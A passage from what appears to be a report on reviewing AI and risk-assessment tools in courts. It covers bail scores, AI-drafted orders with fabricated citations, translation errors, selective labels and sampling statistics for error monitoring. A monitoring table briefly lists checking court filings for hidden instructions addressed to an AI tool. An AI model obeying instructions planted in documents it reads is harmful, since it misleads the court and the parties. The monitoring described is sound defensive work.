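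Drift is harder to measure because reviewers also need to know what happened later. In the Netherlands, much of that information already exists, because the justice ministry's research centre measures reoffending every two years among people found guilty, people released from prison and people who have finished community service or probation supervision. The latest figures cover 2012 to 2022, according to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026). If researchers could link the individual records behind those figures to the scores officers saw, they could check whether OxRec's predictions moved away from actual rates after 2018. Group averages alone would not be enough, because they don't show what the tool predicted for the same people.

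Estimating how often tools fail also requires records of the tests that found nothing wrong. Newspapers report errors such as a swapped formula, but rarely report that a court checked its software and found it correct. A public register could list every check of an installed tool, with its date, the software version and the result. By mid-December 2025 the Dutch register had an entry for OxRec, so the services could have recorded the faults there about two months before the public heard about them.

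## Do the people who read each output catch its errors?

Dutch probation officers had little chance of noticing that OxRec's formulas were swapped, because each score looked plausible. Courts that rely on output checks are usually thinking of more visible errors, such as an invented case. Studies of real judges show that they often depart from risk scores, but the studies don't show that judges do so when the scores are wrong. Judges have also recently issued orders with errors that a few minutes of checking would have exposed.

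### Risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky's courts already had pretrial risk scores when a 2011 law required judges to consider them in their first bail decision, according to the slides for *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. The law also made release without a money bond the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, by law professor Megan Stevenson, used data on more than one million criminal cases to study what happened after the law took effect. In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept (2020) reported. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

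It is hard to tell whether these judges were ignoring good advice or correcting bad advice. The law only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, perhaps because many of those excused from bail would otherwise have paid it. Missed hearings and crime before trial also increased. Stevenson compared periods before and after the law, so other changes may explain some of her findings. Later laws gave judges more freedom to ignore the recommendations, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*.

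In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac compared Kentucky with Virginia, where judges see risk scores at sentencing. According to the summary in the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018), the tools in both states recommended less incarceration for many people but had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Individual judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

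In a fuller study of Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, although the tool rates young people as more likely to reoffend. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who overrides a score for this reason may accept the prediction, so the override doesn't mean the judge has found an error.

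*Man and machine* reviews the wider research and concludes that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence about when overriding them improves or worsens decisions.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided the main weakness of the Kentucky study by comparing cases from the same period. The statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, they gave the judge a printout with the person's PSA scores, a recommendation based on them, and the person's age and criminal history. For odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without the printout. The two groups should therefore have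 differed only in whether the judge received it. Cases entered the trial over 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. A defence lawyer sometimes added details about the person's job, family and time in the area.

The tool's printout made little overall difference to what the judges decided. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found no significant improvement in the accuracy of their decisions. A decision counted as accurate if the judge set cash bail for someone who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, or did not set it for someone who wouldn't have. The paper also found that following the tool automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judges made.

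This is good evidence that judges can improve on a tool, and some evidence against the fear that people generally do whatever a score suggests. Judges may do better because they have information the tool lacks. *Man and machine* gives the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo, but also warns that judges can introduce errors when they read demeanour or are tired.

But the trial doesn't show that judges check the scores. A judge who ignores the scores won't be misled by a faulty one, but won't notice the fault either. If Dane County's software had swapped two formulas, as the Dutch software did, the same judges might have made equally good decisions without anyone discovering the error.

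### Overrides that depend on the defendant

People may also trust a tool more for some groups than for others. Criminal Legal News describes 2019 research which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk person if that person was Black. Stevenson explained that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants but a warning sign for Black defendants. Her own study found that requiring the scores had no effect on racial disparities overall, which doesn't rule out unequal treatment within one risk category.

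A single override rate can hide racial differences in how often judges reject a tool's recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends release for 500 Black and 500 white defendants with the same score, and judges reject the recommendation for 150 of the Black defendants and 50 of the white defendants. The overall override rate is 20%, but the rate is 30% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants. A study of the tool alone would miss this difference in how the court treats the two groups, even if the tool treats them equally.

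### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) points out that this bias is most harmful when people accept a wrong recommendation on a task they would have got right by themselves.

Anchoring is a related problem. People who see a figure or proposed answer before forming their own view tend to end up closer to it than they otherwise would. A judge who reads "high risk" first may then search the police report for reasons to agree. The Los Angeles judges who worried about tentative rulings were describing this effect.

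The Dane County results suggest that judges anchor only weakly on bail scores, since they decided much the same way with or without the printout. A draft ruling could influence them more, because it supplies reasons as well as a result and leaves a judge who accepts it with less to write. The findings about a six-point score may therefore not apply to ten pages of persuasive text.

The third cause is that checking becomes tedious when errors are rare. If a tool makes a serious error in 50 of every 1,000 draft orders, and judges who are wary of it catch 80% of these errors, ten get through. Suppose the maker then improves the tool until only 20 drafts in 1,000 contain such an error. If the judges come to trust it and catch only 40%, 12 errors get through, so the court's orders are slightly worse even though the tool is much better.

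Lack of time makes all of this more likely. Worledge and colleagues studied how the Los Angeles County Superior Court reviews requests for default judgments, which it can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. Its staff receive as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt collection cases. Research attorneys have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in each case, and they spend an average of four minutes doing it. The files average about 55 pages, so they have roughly four seconds a page.

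### Faulty orders from two federal judges

In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. Their errors helped prompt the New York bill on judicial misconduct. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges that October, and they explained in their replies how the orders were issued with errors in them.

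In an order dated June 30, Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. According to Grassley's letter (2025), the defendants' lawyers told Neals on July 22 that the order attributed to their clients statements they had never made, included quotations that did not appear in the cited cases, and misreported the outcomes of some of those cases.

In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that the intern who used ChatGPT had broken a rule that staff knew only by word of mouth and that he has since put in writing. Every opinion in his chambers was supposed to go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but staff released an early draft that had skipped these reviews. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the case.

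Wingate's order of July 20 temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named the wrong parties, misquoted the state law, made factual claims that the evidence didn't support, and referred to four individuals who do not appear in the case. The state's lawyers noticed the errors, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft, and that the court had published it before the usual review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight".

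Neither judge says in his letter whether he read the order before it was issued. Grassley said in a speech that both judges had approved the orders, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. If the judges' accounts are right, we can learn little from these cases about how well a careful reader spots errors, because nobody read the drafts carefully. The cases do show that a court can require drafts to be checked and still publish an unchecked one, and that a court relying on the rule alone would have had no warning.

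The replies also describe useful fixes. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk must now independently review every draft before he sees it, and staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final version. The printouts make the check much harder to skip, because a missing one is easy to notice.

Nobody knows how many similar orders remain uncorrected. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew judges had acted over suspected AI use in court filings but didn't track these incidents nationally. Its interim guidance came out on July 31, after both orders, and recommends that court staff independently verify everything AI produces.

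### Fake cases in two California courts

Judges can also sign documents from lawyers that contain AI errors. In March 2026, a California appeal court published an opinion on a former couple's dispute over a dog named Kyra. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reproduces the opinion in full.

The woman who had the dog opposed shared custody in a declaration that cited a non-existent case, *Marriage of Twigg*. Her lawyer had also cited it in a letter, along with a second fake case. The man's lawyer didn't look up either case. After the hearing, the court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, asked the man's lawyer to write the formal order. She included both fake cases, and the commissioner signed it. The commissioner has since become a judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*.

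It isn't clear that AI invented *Twigg*. The woman had found it in a Reddit article by a blogger. The appeal court described the second case as apparently AI-generated, and the woman's lawyer admitted that AI might have supplied further false details she later gave about *Twigg*.

She also said she had assumed the citations in the trial court's records were reliable because someone must have vetted them. The commissioner's signature had made the fake case more convincing to the next reader. The Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* warns more generally that each person who repeats a false citation makes it look more trustworthy.

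The error came out on appeal, as defenders of output checks would expect. The appeal court held that the commissioner was wrong to rely on fictional cases, but it left the order in place. The man couldn't complain about the citations because his own lawyer had drafted the order and hadn't objected to them. The court fined the woman's lawyer $5,000.

California already had a standard that judges who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify its output. The appeal court noted that the standard seemed to cover only AI that judges or their staff use, and added that checking orders drafted by lawyers is equally important.

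The second case is more troubling because a lawyer had warned the judge. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (California Court of Appeal, 2026), a mother asked for a restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's lawyer filed a brief that cited a non-existent case and misstated the legal definition of abuse. The mother's lawyer promptly told the judge about both mistakes.

The judge ruled for the father and copied that part of his brief almost word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol. In May 2026 the appeal court reversed the decision and sent the case to a different judge. The appeal court didn't say whether AI had produced the fake case, but the judge's mistake would be equally serious either way. It suggests how easily a judge can adopt ready-made text.

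Lawyers found the errors in all four cases, which supports the argument that the opposing side is a valuable check. But this check requires an opposing side that takes part, and in Los Angeles debt collection cases only 6% of defendants respond.

### A tool that helped people check

Human review without AI also misses many errors. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, trained law students examined 188 debt collection cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, they found a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before the court granted judgment. At 30,000 requests a year and a 4% error rate, the court would order about 1,200 people to pay when it should have refused the request.

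The researchers then built an assistant to help court staff find these defects. It uses language models to check each case against seven requirements, such as proof that the company owns the debt. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original file. The person reviewing the case makes the final decision.

In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%. Three people assessed each case separately, and the researchers treated the majority view as the correct answer.

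This is encouraging, but the tool's designers ran the test, and their subjects were law students, who had more time than court staff. A busy attorney might use the highlights to check faster, or might stop checking and accept every recommendation. An average gain can also hide cases in which the assistant led someone to abandon a correct answer. Debt collection rules are unusually specific, so the results may not carry over to rulings that depend on judgment.

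The way a tool presents its answer seems to matter. Earlier research cited by Worledge and colleagues found that explanations of how a model reached its answer can make people rely on it more even when it is wrong, while evidence that people can verify reduces this overreliance. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time the students needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries did not improve their speed or quality, which is a concern for courts that are buying tools mainly to summarise.

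Links to the source help most when a tool's claim can be checked against a passage in the file, and less when the tool reports that something is missing. If it reports no proof of the last payment date, a reviewer has to search the file to find out whether the tool missed a page.

Another safeguard is to have judges write down their own view before they see the output. This prevents the output from anchoring that view and creates a record for reviewers. If a judge first wrote "release" and then changed it to "bail" after seeing a score, reviewers can see that the tool had an effect and ask whether the change was an improvement. However, the judge has to do the work twice, which takes a minute for a bail decision but could use up all the time a drafting tool saves on a long motion.

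### What an override rate can't show

Courts can easily count how often people depart from a tool, but this doesn't measure how carefully they check its outputs. The following invented figures, each for 1,000 outputs, show why.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Outputs overridden | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reader | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
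| Poor tool, inattentive reader | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Poor tool, reader who trusts instinct | 100 | 200 | 20 | 80 | 180 |

The readers in the first two rows both override 1% of outputs, but one catches every error and the other misses 90. The third reader overrides 20% and so looks the most independent, but replaces 180 correct outputs and still accepts most of the wrong ones.

The Dutch officers' 78% agreement with OxRec is just as ambiguous. So is the rise in Kentucky's override rate as old habits returned, because it doesn't show whether bail decisions got better or worse. Edit counts for drafting tools have the same weakness, since a judge who rewrites every paragraph for style may leave a false quotation untouched.

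Sudden changes in the override rate are still worth investigating, such as when judges in one courthouse stop overriding a tool altogether or override it three times as often for one group. But investigators need to know which outputs were wrong to interpret the change.

### Experiments that would settle it

The most direct way to find out whether readers catch errors is to give them drafts with known errors. A court could have a tool draft rulings on closed cases and ask experienced lawyers to insert mistakes into some of the drafts. One might contain a false quotation, another might give the wrong date, and a third might leave out the losing side's best argument. Judges would then review the drafts without knowing which ones the lawyers had altered. Researchers could measure what share of each kind of error the judges caught and how many correct passages they made worse.

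Judges who know they are taking part in a test will probably read more carefully than usual, so their results would be a best case. Errors in the test should also be about as rare as they are in practice, since people search harder when every second draft contains one. Mixing test files into ordinary work would be more realistic, but staff would have to make sure that nobody issued an altered draft as a real order.

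Such a test can't show whether a court decides better with the tool than without it. To find that out, researchers need to randomise access to the tool, as they did in Dane County. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone. The researchers could also see all the information the judges had when they decided, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the score from that of other factors.

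The same design would suit a drafting tool. The Los Angeles court could give judges AI drafts only for motions in even-numbered cases, then have lawyers who don't know which rulings involved AI look for errors in both groups. If the rulings written with AI contained more errors, the judges' checking would not be making up for the tool's mistakes.

The choice of judges would affect the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to a tool in different ways, and examines how these differences change the effect that a trial measures. A trial with sceptical judges could show no harm from a faulty tool that would mislead less sceptical judges elsewhere. Researchers should include judges with different habits and report results for each judge as well as the average.

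## What a review of a court's AI tool should measure, and in how many cases

Few courts could afford to run a randomised trial every month, so a continuous review has to rely mostly on what staff can count in their ordinary work. Courts have no standard list of measures. The nearest US equivalent, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), covers AI in general and comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It sorts monitoring into six categories, to which the table adds examples for a court.

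| Category | Question | Example for a court |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Recalculating a sample of risk scores |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logging the hours when a drafting tool was down |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and of high quality? | Recording what judges change in drafts |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Looking for hidden instructions to the tool in filings |
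| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Checking that judges disclosed AI use where they had to |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Comparing results for people with and without lawyers |

Rao and colleagues describe the methods for this work as still at an early stage. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how far performance could fall before someone should step in, and how to respond to an anomaly. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor as an open question. A court can borrow the categories, but it has to work out its own measures and limits.

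### Risk scores

The easiest check on a risk score is to calculate it again from the person's records. If a software fault puts one person in five in the wrong category, a random sample of 20 scores has a 99% chance of including at least one of these errors. Correct software makes no arithmetic mistakes, so a single unexplained mismatch is reason to investigate. This check doesn't test whether the formula predicts well.

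To test calibration, reviewers have to wait for outcomes, and they need many more cases. Suppose 100 people each have a predicted 20% chance of missing court. Even if the prediction is exactly right, anywhere from 12 to 28 of them could easily miss a hearing by chance. With 400 people the margin is four percentage points either way, and with about 1,500 it is two. A court that wants this precision for every score and every ethnic group needs many thousands of outcomes, so most courts could test calibration only about once a year. According to *Man and machine*, very few validation studies report calibration.

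Reviewers also need two error rates for each group: the share of people who came to court that the tool had rated high risk, and the share of people who missed court that it had rated low risk. Overall accuracy can't replace these rates. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time.

All these measures depend on the outcome the court chooses. Missed hearings are a more reliable outcome than rearrests because the court records missed hearings itself, whereas rearrests depend partly on police resources.

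Missing data is easy to overlook because people without a score don't appear in statistics about scores. In the Utah trial of the PSA, the software couldn't score people whose out-of-state records it was unable to read. *Triage Score* describes their number as unknown but not huge. A review should count these people and check whether they come mostly from one group. It should also find out how the software handles missing data, because a score will be too low if the software treats a missing criminal record as a clean one.

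The review should also record when judges override the tool and why, although reviewers can't tell from the override rate alone whether the judge or the tool was right.

### The outcomes nobody can see

A person in jail can't miss a hearing. This causes the problem of selective labels, in which the decision a tool is supposed to inform also determines whether anyone can check whether the tool was right.

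Suppose a tool gives 1,000 defendants the same score, which means a 28% chance of missing court. Judges detain 400 of them and release 600, of whom 120 (20%) miss court. The 28% could still be right for the whole group, because the judges may have detained the people most likely to miss court, perhaps based on something in the file that the tool doesn't use. A reviewer who only compares 20% with 28% will overlook this and conclude that the tool exaggerates the risk.

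| Share of the 400 detained people who would have missed court if released | Rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 20%, the same as those released | 20% |
| 40% | 28% |
| All | 52% |

The court's records fit every row. If the third row is true, the tool is perfectly calibrated, and lowering its scores to match the 20% would make it worse.

Counting detained people as successes is a worse mistake, since it produces the 12% in the top row. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the people denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. The same problem affects people who get bail but can't pay it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and then the defendant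 either pays or doesn't.

Steging and Zbiegień trained models using five alternative ways of handling the detained people: leaving their records unchanged, assuming they would all have missed court, excluding them, excluding them but giving more weight to similar released people, or assigning them the outcomes of similar released people. The choice of method affected the models' predictions, sometimes more than the type of model did. Each method relies on an assumption that nobody can test with the data.

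Comparing lenient and strict judges can narrow the uncertainty if the court assigns cases at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of people. Suppose a strict judge made the 600 releases above, while a lenient judge released 800 of another 1,000 defendants and 184 of those released missed court. The extra 200 releases led to 64 more people missing court, a rate of 32%. Only 200 outcomes in the lenient judge's group are unknown, so the rate for everyone must lie between 18.4% and 38.4%. Data from the strict judge alone would only place it between 12% and 52%.

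Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach in a 2018 study that *Man and machine* reviews. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they had to try a range of assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some people have no realistic chance of release, for example because they are legally ineligible for bail. Giving more weight to people who were released can't make up for the missing data on those who never are.

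The 32% figure also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, plus some others. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* examines how this kind of assumption can fail when judges see or interpret evidence differently. Kleinberg's results give some reason for caution, because the stricter judges in that study jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than picking the riskiest.

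Randomised trials are better at measuring a tool's effect on decisions. In the Utah trial, which covered 9,855 cases in four counties, judges who didn't see the PSA set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who saw it. But the researchers randomised who saw the score, not who went free, so they had to compare people with similar files to estimate what those given cash bail would have done without it. This comparison is more convincing in Utah than in most places because the judges decided without a hearing, using papers the researchers also had.

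Even a complete set of outcomes would not tell a judge how a decision would change what a defendant does. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge doesn't intervene. *Triage Score* separates defendants who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would reoffend either way, those whom bail would stop from reoffending, and those whom it would make more likely to reoffend. Two defendants can have the same well-calibrated risk score and belong to different groups.

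In a blind second reading, another judge reads the same file without seeing the score or the original decision and records what they would have done. This costs much less than a trial. If second readers would have released many of the people detained after a high score, the score may be making judges more likely to detain people. A second reading can't show whether those people would have come to court if released.

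### Drafting and research tools

Reviewers of a tool that writes text have to decide what counts as an error before they start. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds: a case that doesn't exist, a case name that doesn't match the reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a real case that doesn't support the point. A review should count these separately, because a single error rate would give a wrong page number the same weight as an invented case.

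Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues built 1,300 test passages, mostly excerpts from appeal briefs, altered half of the passages, and asked AI systems to find the errors. GPT-5, with access to legal and web searches, caught the most errors (84.4%), but about 59% of its flags were false. It found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false flags (about 24% of its flags) but missed more than a third of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. In a court where errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false.

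The reference database also affects the result. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of US judgments. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues more generally that reported rates of false citations depend on how much the database covers. A court that switches databases may therefore see its error rate change even though the tool hasn't.

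Citation checks are also too narrow. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that evaluators check whether the authority supports each important legal claim in that jurisdiction, on that date and at that stage of the case, and look for authority the tool left out. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described how a research tool might say that Missouri courts are split on temporary insanity and cite a real case that doesn't say what the tool claims.

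Facts need a similar check against the file. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) focuses on claims that the testimony doesn't support and facts that the summary omits. Omissions are harder to find. To catch them, the reviewer can read the file and list each side's main arguments and the facts they depend on before opening the draft. This takes longer, but it keeps the draft from influencing that list.

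Reviewers should also sort the judge's edits into changes of fact, law, reasoning and style. A rise in factual corrections is a useful warning, but a fall is as ambiguous as a low override rate, so reviewers need to check a sample of drafts themselves.

The court should say whether it is counting errors per citation or per draft. A vendor could truthfully advertise that only 2% of citations are wrong, even though about 33% of drafts would contain at least one wrong citation, assuming each draft has 20 citations and the errors occur independently.

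### Translation and chatbots

The Orange County Superior Court in California has published unusually detailed results for its translation tool. Certified translators reviewed 113 sections of educational material and video scripts between October 2024 and April 2025, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts*.

| Reviewers' verdict | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
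| Accurate, no changes needed | 80% | 57% |
| Minor errors | 17% | 39% |
| Major errors | 3% | 4% |
| BLEU score | 66.21 | 63.71 |

BLEU automatically scores, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's words and phrases match an expert's. The two BLEU scores are close, although the translators had to correct more than twice as large a share of the Vietnamese sections. BLEU also can't show whether an error matters, since leaving out "not" reverses a court order but may barely change the score.

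The figures for major errors are very uncertain. If half the 113 sections were in each language, 4% is about two sections, and the true rate could be as high as 12%. The court used the tool on simple material first and is now moving to juvenile court reports, which typically exceed 100 pages. A low error rate on video scripts is weak evidence of how the tool will perform on these reports. Reviewers should check a few passages from each of many reports. Mistakes in the same report often have the same cause, so reviewers would learn much less from 50 passages in one report than from one passage in each of 50 reports.

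Reviewers have to count errors that change the meaning separately from clumsy wording. Stanford Legal Design Lab gives the example of "warrant" translated as "court order", which reads smoothly but makes an arrest warrant sound less serious. CRLA (2026), a Californian legal aid organisation, reports that at least 32 county courts used machine translation at counters and self-help centres at various times since about 2020. The software translated DUI (drunk driving) as IUD (a contraceptive device) and produced the message "Sting the judge to reduce a fever". CRLA says errors like these cause people to miss court dates and filing deadlines. How often such serious errors occurred is unknown, because nobody has published the number of translations.

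For a chatbot that advises people without lawyers, reviewers should mainly ask what would happen if someone followed its answer. They can ask it about real deadlines and forms and compare the replies with the court's rules. They should also read a sample of real conversations, because people leave out important facts or ask about the wrong problem, and even an accurate answer can then mislead them. For example, if a tenant asks how to file a complaint against a landlord and doesn't mention an eviction hearing the next day, correct filing instructions won't help them keep their home. Conversations also don't show whether people acted on the advice, so the court should compare rates of rejected filings and missed deadlines between people who used the chatbot and similar people who didn't.

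### Versions, complaints, corrections and appeals

Of the records that are useful for every kind of tool, the most important is which version produced each output. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, the newest from late 2025. False citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These were general chatbots, not court products, but the result shows that a newer model can be worse at a task courts care about. The count included only cases that didn't exist or didn't match their references, so subtler errors may have followed a different pattern. A version log misses any change the vendor doesn't announce, but the court can repeat its test questions every week to catch those changes.

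Complaints sometimes reveal faults that reviewers hadn't thought to look for. *Navigating AI in court translation*, guidance from the National Center for State Courts, recommends giving users a way to report errors. But a person who can't read English may not know that a translation is wrong. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so a rise after a court puts up a notice may mean that more people know how to report errors.

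Corrections and appeals are better evidence that something went wrong, because a judge has looked at the problem. But they arrive slowly and miss people who settle or can't afford to appeal. An appeal court may reverse a ruling for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so someone has to read each reversal and compare it with the tool's draft. People who never use the system generate no complaints, corrections or appeals. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, requires monitoring for unintended consequences, which typically includes checking whether some groups aren't using a system at all.

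### How many outputs to check

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no serious errors in 300 outputs would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. When reviewers find no errors, dividing three by the number of outputs checked gives the approximate upper limit on the true rate. Finding none in 30 outputs therefore rules out only rates above roughly 10%.

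This calculation hardly depends on the court's caseload, because a sample of 300 outputs gives about as precise an estimate for 300,000 cases as for 3,000. But it is valid only if the sample is random. If judges choose which drafts to send for review, they may send the ones they are proud of or the ones that annoyed them.

Detecting a change in the error rate is harder than showing that errors are rare. Suppose 2% of outputs contain a serious error and an update doubles this to 4%. The court checks a fixed number of outputs each month and raises an alarm when the number of serious errors reaches a set limit. The table shows two ways of doing this.

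| | 100 a month, alarm at 6 errors | 400 a month, alarm at 14 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors before the change | 2 | 8 |
| Average number of errors after the change | 4 | 16 |
| Months with a false alarm, if nothing has changed | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Chance of an alarm each month after the change | 21% | 73% |
| Average time to detect the change | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |

The percentages come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of errors when every output is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. The smaller sample is slow to reveal the change because six errors in 100 is still unusual when the average is four. Lowering the limit to five would raise the monthly chance of catching the change to 37%, but it would also raise false alarms to 5% of months.

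A monthly sample of 100 cases is large enough to catch bigger failures. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the sample would raise an alarm in the first month 94% of the time. A court that can review only 100 cases a month can also add up the errors from the last four months and use the limit of 14 errors. Four months after the error rate doubles, that total has a 73% chance of triggering the alarm, compared with a 61% chance that at least one of the four monthly checks has done so.

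This assumes that the court knows its starting error rate. If it finds eight errors in its first 400 outputs, its best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.9%. If the true rate was 3% from the start, the alarm at 14 errors would go off in nearly a third of months even though nothing had changed. The court should therefore start with a larger sample or revise its limit after the first few months.

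### Small groups need extra sampling

Suppose 5% of the people who use a court's chatbot write in Vietnamese. A random sample of 400 conversations will include about 20 of theirs. If the tool makes serious errors in 10% of Vietnamese conversations, there is a 12% chance that those 20 contain none. If reviewers find none, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

Reviewers need about 300 Vietnamese conversations without an error to be confident that the error rate for this group is below 1%. They would have to draw 6,000 conversations at random to get that many, so sampling the group separately makes much more sense.

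The court then has to adjust its overall error rate. Suppose it finds ten errors in 100 Vietnamese conversations and six in 300 others. The combined rate is 16 in 400, or 4%, which is too high because Vietnamese conversations make up a quarter of the sample but only 5% of the caseload. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the caseload gives (5% × 10%) + (95% × 2%), or 2.4%. The court should also publish the separate rates, because the overall figure doesn't show that the error rate is five times as high in Vietnamese conversations.

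### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they miss 30% of serious errors, a true rate of 2% looks like 1.4%.

This also makes the alarm less likely to go off when the true rate rises. If the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%, these reviewers see it rise from 1.4% to 2.8%. With 400 outputs a month and the limit still at 14, the chance of an alarm falls from 73% to 24%. Lowering the limit to 11 raises the chance to 57%, with false alarms in about 3% of months.

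The court can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in the material they review. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the court divides their reported error rate by 0.7, so a reported rate of 1.4% becomes an estimated 2%. The reported rate excludes the planted errors.

Planting only a few errors gives a rough correction. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 48% to 86%, which puts the corrected error rate between 1.6% and 2.9%. If they catch 70 of 100, the corrected error rate is between 1.8% and 2.3%. Random variation in the sample of real outputs adds further uncertainty to both ranges.

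Reviewers may also flag outputs that are fine. Because most outputs are fine, even a low rate of false flags can cancel out the missed errors. If reviewers catch 70% of errors but wrongly flag 1% of sound outputs, they will report about 2.4% when the truth is 2%. A standard formula corrects for both mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI systems that grade other AI systems:

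true rate = (reported rate − false flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false flag rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula. The reported rate is the share of outputs that are wrong and caught, plus the share that are sound but flagged. Rearranging that sum gives the true error rate, which in the example is (2.38% − 1%) ÷ (70% − 1%), or 2%.

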